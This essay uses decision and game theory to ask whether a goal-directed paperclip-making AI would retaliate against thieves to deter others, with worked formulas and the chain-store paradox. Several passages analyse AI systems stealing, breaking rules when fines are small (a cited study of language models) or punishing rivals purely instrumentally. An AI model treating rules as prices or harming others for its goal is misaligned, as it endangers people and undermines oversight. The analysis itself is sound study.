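# Would a Goal-Directed AI Retaliate Against Theft to Deter Other Thieves?

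## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

An agent that retaliates gives up something now to hurt whoever wronged it. People often do this out of anger, but an agent without anger could still do it to deter theft. A thief who gets hurt may not come back, and other thieves who hear of it may be put off. Whether deterrence would lead an artificial agent with no feelings about theft to retaliate is a question for decision theory, the mathematical study of how an agent chooses on its own, and game theory, the mathematical study of how agents choose when dealing with one another.

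Suppose an AI runs a paperclip factory and cares only about paperclips. Another agent steals a tonne of its steel wire and uses it up, so the AI can't recover it. Several other agents that could use some wire saw the theft and are watching how the AI responds. The AI could take a few machines off the production line and use them to destroy a store of goods that the thief values. This would make no paperclips, and it would use energy and materials that could have made some. Should the AI do it?

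### The agent

The AI in this story is an expected-value maximiser: it always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value by its own objective. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, illustrates the idea with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4), or £3. For an agent with other concerns than money the sum has the same shape:

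EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(s, a)

Here *a* is an action, *s* is a way the world might be, Cr(s) is how probable the agent thinks *s* is, and U(s, a) is how much the agent values the result of taking *a* in *s*.

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined agent of this kind whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. In *Paperclip maximizer*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky defines its score as the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Paperclips count no matter who holds them, which will turn out to limit the case for retaliation. Such an agent does most things for instrumental reasons, meaning for what they bring about rather than for their own sake. For example, it oils its machines because oiled machines make more paperclips.

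It has the same sort of reason to mind losing wire, and so would an agent with almost any other goal. Bostrom (2012) calls this instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. Agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, because some means serve nearly every end. Matter and energy can become paperclips, computers, backup systems or defences, and an agent that wants to calculate the decimals of pi could use the last three. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on spending spare resources on checking that it had made 32. Bostrom's clearest cases, though, concern a single superintelligence with no rivals. He writes that where other powerful agents may exist, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways that nobody yet fully understands, and a works that faces thieves is in that position.

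Philosophers dispute whether advanced AI would maximise expected value. The usual argument that it would is that an agent whose choices don't fit expected value theory will accept some series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off, and developers will work hard to make capable systems, which presumably avoid such trades. Bales thinks this argument fails. For one of the theory's four axioms, nobody has shown that violating it exposes an agent to such losses. Avoiding every possible exploit also takes effort and computation that could do more good elsewhere, especially since swindlers have plenty of other methods. And any behaviour can be described as maximising something if we can choose the goal freely, so the claim that an AI maximises expected value doesn't help us predict its behaviour unless we specify its goal. Bales accepts that development may push AI systems some way towards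 maximising expected value. That would probably be enough here, because the story specifies the goal, and an agent that weighed consequences fairly well would face the same choice about the thief.

### Theft where there is no law

Theft here means taking, without consent, resources that another agent controls, whether or not any law forbids it. The word ordinarily implies breaking a property law, but there may be no such law among AIs that no court can reach.

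Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, model such a world. Agents differ in strength, everyone knows the ranking, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. This "jungle economy" is in equilibrium when no agent both wants and is able to take something from a weaker one. One way to get there is for the strongest agent to take what it likes best, then the next strongest to take its favourites from what remains, and so on. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *No Prices No Games!*, restate the model and point out that agents in the jungle hold things but do not own them. Houba and Luttens (2025), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, divide coercion into theft, where the stronger agent takes something and gives nothing back, and coercive trade, where it gives something in return but dictates the terms.

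In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) puts a paperclip-making AI into this jungle. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it ends up with everything. Gans then supposes that the AI starts with no strength and must use resources to gain it. Strength doesn't directly raise the AI's score, so the AI chooses the level that leaves it with the most resources, counting what it can seize from weaker agents and subtracting what it uses to become stronger. An AI deciding whether to retaliate would make a similar calculation, counting the thefts it would prevent instead of the goods it could seize.

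Retaliation does not arise in the jungle, because an agent loses nothing by using its power. Richter and Rubinstein picture the stronger agent turning up at the weaker one's door, and the weaker one moving out. A victim stronger than the thief would therefore just take its wire back, and a weaker victim could do nothing. No agent could build a reputation for toughness either, since they all already know who is stronger than whom. The paperclip case poses a question only because the thief got away with the wire and the victim can still hurt it afterwards, at some loss to itself, in front of agents who do not know whether it will. Richter and Rubinstein mention a variant that comes somewhat closer to this case, in which the outcome of each contest is uncertain.

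### Retaliation and the things it resembles

Retaliation means harming a thief after the theft, beyond recovering what the thief took, and at some sacrifice to oneself. Victims of theft do many other things that look like retaliation.

Defence, such as a fence or a fight at the gate, aims to make the theft fail. Recovery means sending machines to bring the wire home, which is worthwhile whenever the wire is worth more than the trip. Restitution means that the thief hands over something of equal worth. Incapacitation, such as wrecking the lorry that the thief needs for its next raid, prevents thefts even if nobody learns anything from it. A paperclip maximiser might pursue any of these for reasons other than deterrence, which is why, in the opening case, the wire has gone for good and the goods at risk are of no use for stealing.

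Actual responses tend to combine these. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson 2025) models a dispute with the roles reversed, in which a paperclip-making AI needs zinc that humans own and can either buy it or steal it. If it steals, the humans can do nothing and suffer a harm *H*, or respond and bear a loss *C*. Responding means retaking the zinc and punishing the AI, for instance with fines or with caps on its electricity and computing. Thompson solves the game by backward induction, working out the last move first and then the move before it. The humans will respond if *C* is smaller than *H*. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc, because it would do better by trading than by stealing and being punished.

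Responding can benefit the humans immediately, because part of what they gain is the return of their zinc. If they could not recover the zinc, they would bear the expense of the sanction on top of the harm *H*, and would gain nothing unless somebody behaved differently later. The owner of the stolen wire is in that position.

Revenge for its own sake differs from retaliation meant to deter. *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, by McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, collects several definitions of revenge. Jon Elster's avenger accepts some loss or risk to make people suffer because they made the avenger suffer, and Suzanne Uniacke explicitly calls revenge non-instrumental. Spite means wanting, for its own sake, to frustrate another agent's preferences, and vengefulness is spite towards those who did wrong. McCullough and his co-authors use "revenge" more broadly. They propose that humans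 evolved a revenge system because hitting back deterred exploiters, which would explain why an avenger can sincerely want the other person to suffer without thinking about deterrence. An AI need not have any such desire, and without it the AI would have to reach the same act by calculation.

One can test which motive drives punishment by removing the chance to deter. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, let people pay to punish someone who would never find out. Both victims and uninvolved observers often paid, which an agent that punished only to deter would not have done.

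Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, suspect that people also punish to compete. In most laboratory games the punisher loses less than the target, so punishing leaves the punisher better off relative to the target, however the target behaves afterwards. A paperclip maximiser does not value relative standing for its own sake, though it might gain from weakening a rival that would otherwise take more wire.

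### Whom the punishment deters

Specific deterrence discourages the same thief from stealing again. General deterrence discourages other agents who learn of the punishment. (Lawyers often say "special" where this terminology has "specific".)

McCullough and colleagues give a numerical example of specific deterrence. An aggressor gains 2 by making a victim lose 1. If the victim then makes the aggressor lose more than 2, the aggressor ends up worse off than before the attack. But a victim might retaliate on some occasions and not others, so the punishment changes the aggressor's later behavior only if the aggressor takes it as a sign of how the victim will respond next time.

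Onlookers have more to work out, because they have to recognise that the harm was a response to the theft, then judge whether the theft they have in mind is similar enough to draw the same response, and how much it would hurt. An onlooker who took the ruined goods for an accident would learn nothing about the victim. An agent's reputation is what other agents infer from its past conduct about how it will act next, and people do seem to consider their reputation when they retaliate. McCullough and his co-authors cite a finding that a third person's presence doubles the likelihood that a street argument between two men turns violent, although they note that not every study finds more punishment in front of an audience. The paperclip AI faces one thief and several onlookers, so if retaliation does benefit the AI, much of the benefit may well come from its effect on the onlookers.

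### The argument in steps

The case for retaliating can now be set out as six premises.

1. The theft costs the agent something it values.
2. The thief, or other possible thieves, will learn how the agent responded.
3. If they learn that it punished the theft, they will steal less from it than they otherwise would.
4. The thefts this prevents would have cost the agent more than the punishment does.
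5. Nothing cheaper would do as well.
6. Possible thieves believe that the agent would punish again.

If all six hold, the agent has an instrumental reason to retaliate, and a maximiser will act on it.

The requirements that punishment be worth the resources it uses and that no less wasteful means exist closely resemble a view in the philosophy of law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) describes the consequentialist view, which judges punishment by its results: the benefits must outweigh the burdens, and no less burdensome means may achieve the same aim. However, a consequentialist about the law counts the burden on the offender and the offender's family. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought that "all punishment in itself is evil". A paperclip maximiser would see the thief's loss as neither good nor bad, and would count only the resources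 it spends on causing that loss and any effect on paperclips elsewhere. It would therefore have fewer scruples than a state about punishing, but would be no more willing to waste resources on it.

The condition that no alternative prevent as much theft with fewer resources rules out even some retaliation that saves more than it uses. If a better lock would prevent as much theft with fewer resources, the AI would do better to choose the lock. *You can't get more paperclips that way*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, makes the same point about the proposal that a paperclip maximiser should keep humans around for their suggestions. It is not enough that a policy yields some paperclips if another yields more. People often have such alternatives to punishment. Raihani and Bshary report that outside the laboratory, people may withhold help from an offender, move away, or seek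 compensation for the victim. They also find that punishment often provokes the target to hit back, and some experiments found targets less cooperative afterwards, so it is not safe to assume that a punished thief will steal less.

Deterrence also requires potential thieves to believe the threat. A threat is credible if the agent would want to carry it out when the time came, or could not avoid doing so. An agent can try to make its threat credible through commitment, which fixes in advance how it will act later, even if acting that way is then against its interest.

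The main disagreement is over whether a pure maximiser can make such a threat. Sceptics hold that once the wire has been stolen, an agent that always does what is best from then on will save its remaining resources instead of punishing the thief, and that thieves who know this will steal. Defenders reply that a reputation worth protecting, a deliberate change of goals or a policy chosen beforehand can make punishment either worth the resources it uses or unavoidable.

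## When retaliation pays: costs, thefts prevented and alternatives

Suppose for now that anyone who sees the paperclip AI punish a thief believes it would do so again. The AI must still work out whether punishing is worth the resources. It should retaliate only if the cost is below the number of observers, times the fall in each one's chance of stealing, times the loss per theft:

C < n × (q₀ − q₁) × L

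Here C is what the AI loses by retaliating, n is the number of observers, q₀ is each observer's chance of stealing if the AI does nothing, q₁ is that chance after the observer sees the punishment, and L is what the AI loses from each theft. The net gain is the right-hand side minus C, and it must also exceed the net gain from any other response.

The formula leaves out the wire already stolen because the AI has lost it whatever happens next. The size of the first theft therefore matters only if it affects what observers conclude. The theft of a handful of wire could justify as much retaliation as the theft of a tonne if the same agents were watching and would learn the same thing from the response.

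### A worked example

Suppose each theft takes 1,000 paperclips from the AI, retaliation uses up 3,000, and twenty observers will each have one opportunity to steal. If the AI does nothing, each observer will steal with probability 0.4, so the AI expects eight more thefts and a loss of 8,000 paperclips. If seeing the thief punished lowers that probability to 0.1, the AI expects two more thefts and a loss of 2,000. Retaliation then saves an expected 6,000 paperclips, for a net gain of 3,000.

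If the chance falls only to 0.3, retaliation saves 2,000 and leaves the AI 1,000 worse off than if it had done nothing. The break-even point is 0.25. Even if punishment does cut the chance to 0.1, retaliation leaves the AI better off only when there are more than ten observers.

A lock that costs 1,500 and cuts the chance of theft to 0.15 saves 5,000, for a net gain of 3,500. This beats retaliation, even though the lock prevents fewer thefts.

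| Response | Spent on it | Expected losses to later thefts | Net gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Retaliation, chance falls to 0.1 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Retaliation, chance falls to 0.3 | 3,000 | 6,000 | −1,000 |
| Lock, chance falls to 0.15 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,500 |
| Lock, plus retaliation that stops every later theft | 4,500 | 0 | 3,500 |

With the lock in place, the AI expects to lose only 3,000 more paperclips to theft. If it also retaliated, it would give up 3,000 paperclips to save at most 3,000, and it would save that many only if nobody ever stole again.

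The lock is the better choice partly because the example has only one store to protect. If the same wire were spread over ten depots and each needed its own lock, the locks would cost 15,000, more than the thefts they were meant to prevent. A reputation for punishing thieves might protect all ten depots. Retaliation therefore looks best for an agent whose property is scattered or hard to guard.

On the other hand, the example includes only one act of retaliation. Two of the twenty observers will probably steal anyway, and punishing them both would cost another 6,000, twice the net gain. Those punishments would be worthwhile only if they prevented enough further thefts to cover that cost.

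### Estimating the quantities

The cost C is the easiest to estimate, since most of it is the AI's own machine time, energy and materials. It should also include the risk that the thief hits back. A one-in-five chance that the thief responds by doing 5,000 paperclips' worth of damage adds 1,000 to C.

The loss L is the number of paperclips that are never made because of a theft. This may be fewer than the stolen wire would have made, because the AI may be able to buy more, and it may be zero if the thief makes paperclips too. The number n should include only observers whose behaviour could change. This excludes agents that never hear of the punishment, can't reach the wire or have no use for it.

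It is much harder to estimate how much punishment lowers the chance that an observer will steal. The AI either punishes or doesn't, so it never sees how the same observer would have behaved in the other case and has to rely on evidence about similar agents. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) provides some, though on rule-breaking rather than theft. It tested twelve language models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered large purchases, and certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as uncertified ones. In one set of trials, the prompt mentioned a small fine that was unlikely to be imposed. Adding that a peer company had been fined raised compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 8% to 92%, and by Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 12% to 80%. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall, improved by only 11 percentage points,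 which could have been chance.

Observers can evidently differ a great deal, so a careful agent would estimate how much retaliation would reduce each one's chance of stealing and add up the savings instead of multiplying by an average. The experiment also suggests that leaving a theft unpunished can encourage others to steal. When Okamoto and colleagues told the models that a peer had escaped an audit, compliance tended to drop, by 41 points in one model, although the drop was statistically significant in only two of the twelve. The AI should therefore set q₀ to the chance that observers steal after seeing a thief get away with it, which may be higher than the chance before the theft.

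An agent could also simulate its observers. *Law in Silico*, a 2025 paper on simulated societies, reports that when a language model played the inhabitants of several countries, simulated rates of theft, assault and prostitution fell as the inhabitants expected more severe punishment. Such a simulation shows the model's predictions of how people respond, which may differ from how they do respond. It would be more informative if the potential thieves were running on a similar model.

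Human lawmakers face the same difficulty. The legal scholar Kahan, in *The Theory of Value Dilemma*, argues that people can judge from their own feelings how bad a crime is, but not how much offenders gain from it or how likely they are to get caught. The evidence is often weak, so people tend to believe whatever suits their values. For example, those who think the death penalty is morally right also tend to think it deters murder. An AI with no moral feelings about theft might avoid this bias, but it would still lack good evidence.

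### The thief's calculation

An observer's chance of stealing depends on what it expects to gain and lose. The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to do better by it than by spending their time and resources on something else. If an offence brings in Y, and an offender has a chance p of receiving a punishment equivalent to losing f, its expected utility is

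p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is how much the offender values each outcome. For an offender that is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result, this comes down to Y − p × f. If it has nothing better to do, the threat deters it when p × f is greater than Y: when the chance of punishment times its severity exceeds the gain.

The severity f is how much the thief loses, which can be quite different from C, the resources the victim uses to retaliate. The best target for retaliation is something the thief values highly and the victim can destroy using few resources.

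If the AI knew every observer's gain, and every observer calculated perfectly, it would put each observer's chance of stealing at 0 or 1. Chances such as 0.4 and 0.1 reflect the AI's uncertainty about who has a use for wire, who has other ways of getting it and how likely each observer thinks punishment is.

In Becker's model, offenders keep what they took even if they are punished. The same is true of a thief that has already used up the wire. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models alliances deciding whether to strike back, and assumes that an attacker benefits only if no retaliation follows. Thieves are easier to deter if being punished also means losing the loot. Suppose a theft brings in 1,000 and the punishment takes away 2,500. Under Becker's condition, the chance of punishment must exceed 40% to deter a thief that keeps the loot. If the punished thief loses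 the loot as well, anything above about 29% is enough.

### Trading certainty for severity

Only the product of p and f matters to a risk-neutral thief, so a victim can make up for a low chance of punishment with a harsher one. Punishing half of all thefts with a loss of 2,500 and punishing a tenth of them with a loss of 12,500 both give an expected loss of 1,250. The rarer, harsher punishment may take fewer resources, because the victim has to identify fewer thieves. Becker shows that if all offenders were risk neutral, and severity were the only other thing that mattered, society would do best to catch very few offenders and punish them extremely harshly. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) likewise finds that larger punishments reduce the number of punishing agents a group of artificial agents needs.

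The trade works less well if thieves are not risk neutral. Becker proves that raising the chance of punishment deters risk-seeking offenders more than raising its severity by the same percentage, and that the opposite is true for risk-averse offenders. A thief that valued every extra unit of resources equally would be risk neutral about resources, so the trade might work better against some artificial thieves than against people.

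There is also a limit to how severe a punishment can be, since a thief can't lose more than it has. If everything it values is worth 5,000 to it, no punishment will deter it from a theft worth 1,000 unless the chance of punishment is above one in five. Well below that limit, extra severity may already use more of the punisher's resources than it saves. Spending another 500 paperclips on a harsher punishment would save the AI only 200 if it cut each observer's chance of stealing from 0.10 to 0.09. Similarly, *Reflections on Optimal Punishment* (Friedman, 1981) concludes that the right legal punishment depends on the net cost of deterring one more crime, and can be higher or lower than the damage done.

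The evidence on people suggests that making punishment harsher has sharply diminishing returns. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. Three found no deterrent effect from harsher penalties. One of these looked for a drop in offending in Florida at age 18, when young people start to face adult courts, and found almost none. A fourth found that California's "three strikes" law, which threatens 25 years or more in prison for a third serious offence, reduced arrests by about 20% among people with two strikes, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented. In the fifth, a short but nearly certain jail term was very effective at getting people to pay overdue fines. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

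It isn't clear how far this carries over to AI. Nagin suggests that arrest itself hurts people, however light the sentence, because they may lose their jobs and the approval of friends and family. An AI thief without such ties would lose nothing from being identified unless somebody punished it or refused to deal with it.

A small, uncertain punishment can also deter less than no punishment. When Okamoto and colleagues worded the regulation as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. Compliance fell to 34% when they added an unlikely fine of $2,400, and returned to 100% when the fine was large and likely. The cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so a model that minimised expected spending would have broken the rule when facing the unlikely fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, in which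 more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

This effect can occur only if the observer was already reluctant to break the rule. A thief that weighs only gain and loss has no such reluctance to lose, so even a small punishment would make theft slightly less attractive to it. But an AI surrounded by agents that mostly respect its property might do better to threaten no punishment than a trivial one.

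### What a thief has to lose

Barnett (2024), in the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom*, applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximiser that might steal. He argues that if the AI were roughly as capable as a human, theft, fraud and violence would probably be poor ways of getting paperclips, because humans could imprison or deactivate it, which would stop it from buying or making them.

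This makes the potential punishment very severe by the AI's own standard. If it expected to produce a million paperclips over the rest of its existence and could gain a thousand by stealing, a chance of deactivation above one in a thousand would deter it. The argument is much weaker for an AI that could hide its thefts almost perfectly or that nobody could switch off. Barnett limits the example to an AI of about human ability.

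Deactivating the thief would also prevent it from stealing again, so it might be worthwhile even if no other agent were watching. A victim that can only damage some of the thief's goods can make only a far weaker threat.

Barnett adds that an AI that could own property and trade openly would get more paperclips that way than by crime. In Becker's terms, better lawful opportunities make theft less attractive even if the punishment stays the same. *Beyond control: the strategic case for AI rights* argues that fines can deter an AI only if it has assets to lose. *The case for AI property rights* similarly argues that an AI with wages and investments would risk losing them by revolting, while one with no legal standing has nothing to lose. A victim might therefore reduce theft by selling wire to agents that would otherwise steal it, as long as the price made up for the paperclips it could have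 made with that wire.

### Repayment instead of harm

Making a thief compensate the victim, where possible, is better than destroying the thief's goods. The essay *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* argues that agents should respond to wrongs by looking for ways to repair the harm and prevent its recurrence, rather than ways to hurt the wrongdoer. Restitution also discourages the offence, because the wrongdoer pays for the repair.

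Under the essay's proposal, a wrongdoer owes what the victim would have accepted beforehand. If someone gains $100,000 by making another person lose $20,000, the victim might reasonably have asked for the $20,000 plus half of the remaining $80,000, or $60,000 in all. Both would then end up $40,000 ahead. This also limits the penalty, whereas increasing punishments to make up for a lower chance of being punished can make them enormous.

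Even without a theory of justice, an expected-value maximiser has reason to take a thief's goods rather than destroy them. If the thief would lose 3,000 either way, taking the goods deters just as well, and the victim receives something useful. Similarly, Becker prefers fines to prison because a fine transfers resources to somebody else, whereas prison uses them up. Destroying the thief's goods makes sense only if the victim has no use for them, can't sell them or would spend more on carrying them off than they are worth.

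But the thief needs a reason to pay. A court can supply one, and Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, which are private lawsuits for harm. They argue that under current law humans and AIs each do best by trying to disempower or destroy the other, although both would lose heavily from the conflict. They also argue that these rights would reduce the danger. A wronged AI could then sue instead of retaliating, and a thief AI could own something to pay with. Without a court, other agents might refuse to deal with the thief until it paid, or the victim might threaten to destroy the goods if it didn't, which would still rely on the threat of retaliation.

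A commenter on the essay objects that repayment alone won't deter thieves who rarely get caught. If a thief takes 1,000 ten times and is caught once, giving back 1,000 leaves it 9,000 ahead. To deter it, the victims would have to demand at least 10,000. If the thief doesn't have that much, the commenter concludes, they would have to punish it in some other way. Becker also says that fines should exceed the harm when conviction is uncertain, which is the reasoning behind triple damages, and that other punishments must supplement fines when offenders can't pay enough.

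Another commenter replies that the essay is still right that an agent should first look for ways to repair the harm and prevent a recurrence, and should choose to hurt the offender only if nothing else would prevent one. The objector agrees that alternatives should come first, but thinks society has often failed to find any that work.

The objection seems correct, but it supports retaliation in fewer cases than it may appear to. A thief with enough assets can pay for all ten thefts, and the victims get the money. Harm without repayment has an advantage only against thieves that are hard to catch, too poor to pay, and have something else to lose, such as their freedom to operate. A maximiser that could compare every option accurately would make the same choice whatever order it considered them in. Considering repair first would matter more for an agent with limited time to think, which might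 otherwise settle on retaliation before noticing an option that uses fewer resources.

### Locks, guards and counterattacks

People spend heavily to avoid theft. Becker lists guards, locks, alarms, insurance and taxis taken to avoid walking. He estimates that Americans spent about $2 billion on some of these in 1965, and thinks the total was far higher. In his model, each potential victim minimises the sum of the harm from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the victim's share of the cost of punishing them.

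He also notes that offenders can switch to other victims. Locks and retaliation might therefore both work largely by diverting thieves to other targets, reducing thefts from one victim by much more than they reduce theft overall. A public-spirited agent would count this as a drawback, but an agent that cared only about paperclips would ignore other victims' losses unless those losses meant fewer paperclips.

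Guarding prevents theft without punishment. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being present, as "sentinels", rather than by arresting people afterwards. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and street corners accounted for half of all calls to the police. When researchers had the police roughly double their patrols at some of these places, calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. A review of nine such programmes found no sign that much crime had moved to nearby streets, so switching may be less common than Becker's reasoning suggests. The paperclip AI should therefore find out where most thefts happen before spending anything on punishing thieves.

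Sometimes a victim can take its property back by the same method the thief used. In *Double-Spend Counterattacks*, Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues (2020) study a theft that is possible with Bitcoin and similar currencies, whose users accept whichever version of the transaction record has the most computing work behind it. A thief sells some coins for dollars, then rents enough computing power to produce a new version of the record in which the sale never happened. Renting this power can cost the thief very little overall, because the thief also earns the currency's rewards for computing work. A potential victim can make the theft harder by waiting longer before treating a payment as final, since the thief then has to rewrite more of the record.

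The victim can also rent computing power and restore the original version. In the model, the prospect of this counterattack is enough to prevent the theft, and by February 2020 there was preliminary evidence of real counterattacks on Bitcoin Gold, a smaller currency. This result depends on the assumptions that each further round of attack costs more than the last and that the victim, such as a currency exchange, also suffers harm to its reputation if the theft succeeds. In an earlier informal analysis, David Vorick did not assume that attacks became less profitable over time, and he concluded that counterattacks would not deter thieves.

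## Whether a threat to punish is believed in repeated dealings

The worked example assumed that observers who see the AI punish one thief will expect it to punish the next. A shrewd observer might doubt this, since each retaliation uses 3,000 paperclips' worth of resources and recovers no wire.

### One theft

Suppose there is one thief, one theft and nobody watching, and the theft has lost the AI 1,000 paperclips. Retaliating would lose it another 3,000 and recover none of the first 1,000, so the AI does nothing. A thief that can work this out will steal even if the AI has threatened to punish it, because the threat doesn't change what the AI will prefer after the theft.

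Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023) call this step "forget the bygones" in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*. They list it among the postulates behind backward induction and relax it to explain why people often depart from what the theory prescribes. An expected-value maximiser can't relax it in the same way, because a past loss lowers the value of all its options equally and so doesn't change which is best.

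A threat to punish a single theft can still be credible if responding recovers enough, as in Thompson's model of an AI that can buy or steal the humans' zinc. The letters below are Thompson's, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Outcome | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys the zinc | E_a (4) | E_h (4) |
| The AI steals it and the humans do nothing | S_a (10) | −H (−6) |
| The AI steals it and the humans sanction the AI | −P (−5) | −C (−4) |

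With these payoffs, the humans would rather lose 4 than 6, so they would sanction a theft. The AI expects −5 from stealing and 4 from buying, so it buys. If the humans would lose 8 by imposing the sanction, they would accept the loss of 6 instead. The AI would then expect 10 from stealing, and it would steal. Making the sanction harsher wouldn't help, because the AI knows the humans would not impose it. Thompson compares this to societies that tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive.

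Thompson also considers an AI too strong for the humans to punish. Because they couldn't retake the zinc, they would lose both H and C if they tried, so they never try.

Thompson's humans have another response, which is to move some of their zinc production to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. This threat is credible because moving makes the humans better off once the local AI has started taking everything. The local AI may then prefer to "skim", taking little enough that they stay. If it gets S from taking everything once, s in each period after the humans leave, and T in each period from skimming, it skims when

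δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 saying how much a gain next period is worth compared with the same gain now. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, it skims if δ is at least 0.5. Similarly, the owner of the wire could credibly threaten to move its stock or stop trading with the thief if that would be in its own interest after a theft.

### Twenty thieves in turn

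With other potential thieves watching, the AI has something to gain from punishing the first one. But the economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that this may not be enough to make a threat to punish believable. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) retells his example in detail. A chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town one potential competitor decides whether to open a shop. The competitors decide one after another, and everyone sees all the earlier moves. The chain can respond to a new shop by starting a price war, which hurts both sides, or by sharing the market.

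To apply the same game to theft, suppose the twenty observers from the worked example get their chances to steal one at a time, in a known order. Each observer gains by stealing if the AI does nothing and loses if the AI punishes the theft. The AI loses 1,000 paperclips if it leaves a theft unpunished and 4,000 in total if it punishes the theft.

After the twentieth theft, there is nobody left to deter, so punishing the twentieth thief would waste 3,000 paperclips. That thief knows this and steals. The nineteenth thief can work out that the twentieth will steal whatever happens, so the AI would gain nothing by punishing the nineteenth either. The nineteenth therefore steals too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier thief, back to the first. All twenty steal, the AI never punishes, and it loses 20,000 paperclips.

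A record of punishment doesn't change this. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1981) explains that even if the chain store had fought every competitor so far, the next one should, by the same logic, still expect a peaceful response. Competitors would remain completely confident in their prediction even after seeing something they thought would never happen.

The AI would do better if punishment did deter thieves. Suppose it punished the first three, the next fourteen stayed away, and the last three stole without punishment. The AI would lose 12,000 on the first three and 3,000 on the last three. The total of 15,000 is 5,000 less than it would lose if it never punished anyone.

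Selten accepted the induction argument but would not have followed it. *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (Gagen, 2013) quotes him as saying that, as the chain store, he would try to deter competitors and "would be very surprised if it failed to work." He had not met anyone who said they would do otherwise. Mathematically trained people saw that the induction was valid but refused to use it as a practical guide. Selten conjectured that this would remain true even if all the players understood the argument and knew that the others did. He called the conflict a paradox because the proof did not make deterrence seem less sensible.

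His own explanation was that people decide by routine and imagination as well as by reasoning, and don't always follow the reasoning. That may explain how a shopkeeper behaves, but it gives a perfect maximiser no reason to punish.

Trockel asks what the eighth competitor should think if the store has fought the first seven. It could trust the proof and enter, risking a fight, or it could stay out. In Selten's numbers, the store earns 5 in a town with no competitor, 2 if it shares the market and 0 if it fights. It would earn 40 by sharing all twenty towns. If the seven fights keep the next nine competitors out, the store earns 45 from those nine towns alone, so fighting could have been a sensible plan. Seven punishments would be too many for the paperclip AI, because they would bring its losses to 28,000, more than it would lose by letting all twenty thieves steal.

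The proof also requires the thieves to be very sure of one another's reasoning. Milgrom and Roberts trace the result to common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that the store does best by sharing and that competitors do best by entering if it will share, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argues that a player should instead treat such a game as a one-player decision and assign its own probabilities to later moves. An AI that did this would again have to estimate how much punishment lowers each observer's chance of stealing. If it believed that thieves expect past behaviour to continue, it could have good reason to punish the early ones.

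Punishing theft to deter later thieves seems reasonable when the thieves learn mainly from experience. If they reason as well as the AI does, the AI would have to predict that punishment will not deter them. Punishment might still deter these thieves if they were unsure what the AI wants, or if the AI had changed its own goals so that it wanted to punish.

### No known last thief

The unravelling starts from the last thief, so it can't begin if nobody knows which thief will be last. Suppose a new thief gets a chance to steal in every period, with no fixed end. Thieves stay away as long as the AI has punished every theft so far, but if it ever leaves one unpunished, a thief steals in every later period.

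Now somebody steals, perhaps to test the AI. Punishing costs C at once and keeps later thieves away. Doing nothing saves C but costs the AI L, the loss from a theft, in every later period. Next period's loss counts for δL today, the loss after that for δ²L, and so on, which adds up to δL / (1 − δ). Punishing is therefore at least as good as doing nothing if

C ≤ δL / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

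δ ≥ C / (C + L)

If punishing a thief costs 3,000 (C) and each theft loses 1,000 (L), the discount factor must be at least 3,000 / 4,000, or 0.75, for punishment to be worthwhile. At 0.75, the discounted losses from all later thefts add up to 3,000, the same as the cost of punishing. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) makes the same comparison in a chain-store model that has a last period. In that model, the store should never fight, however long the game lasts, if fighting costs at least as much as the discounted value of keeping competitors out forever.

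The more the punisher loses by punishing, the more patient it must be. If the risk that the thief hits back adds 1,000 to C, as in the earlier example, the threshold discount factor rises to 0.8. If C were only 500, the threshold would be one third.

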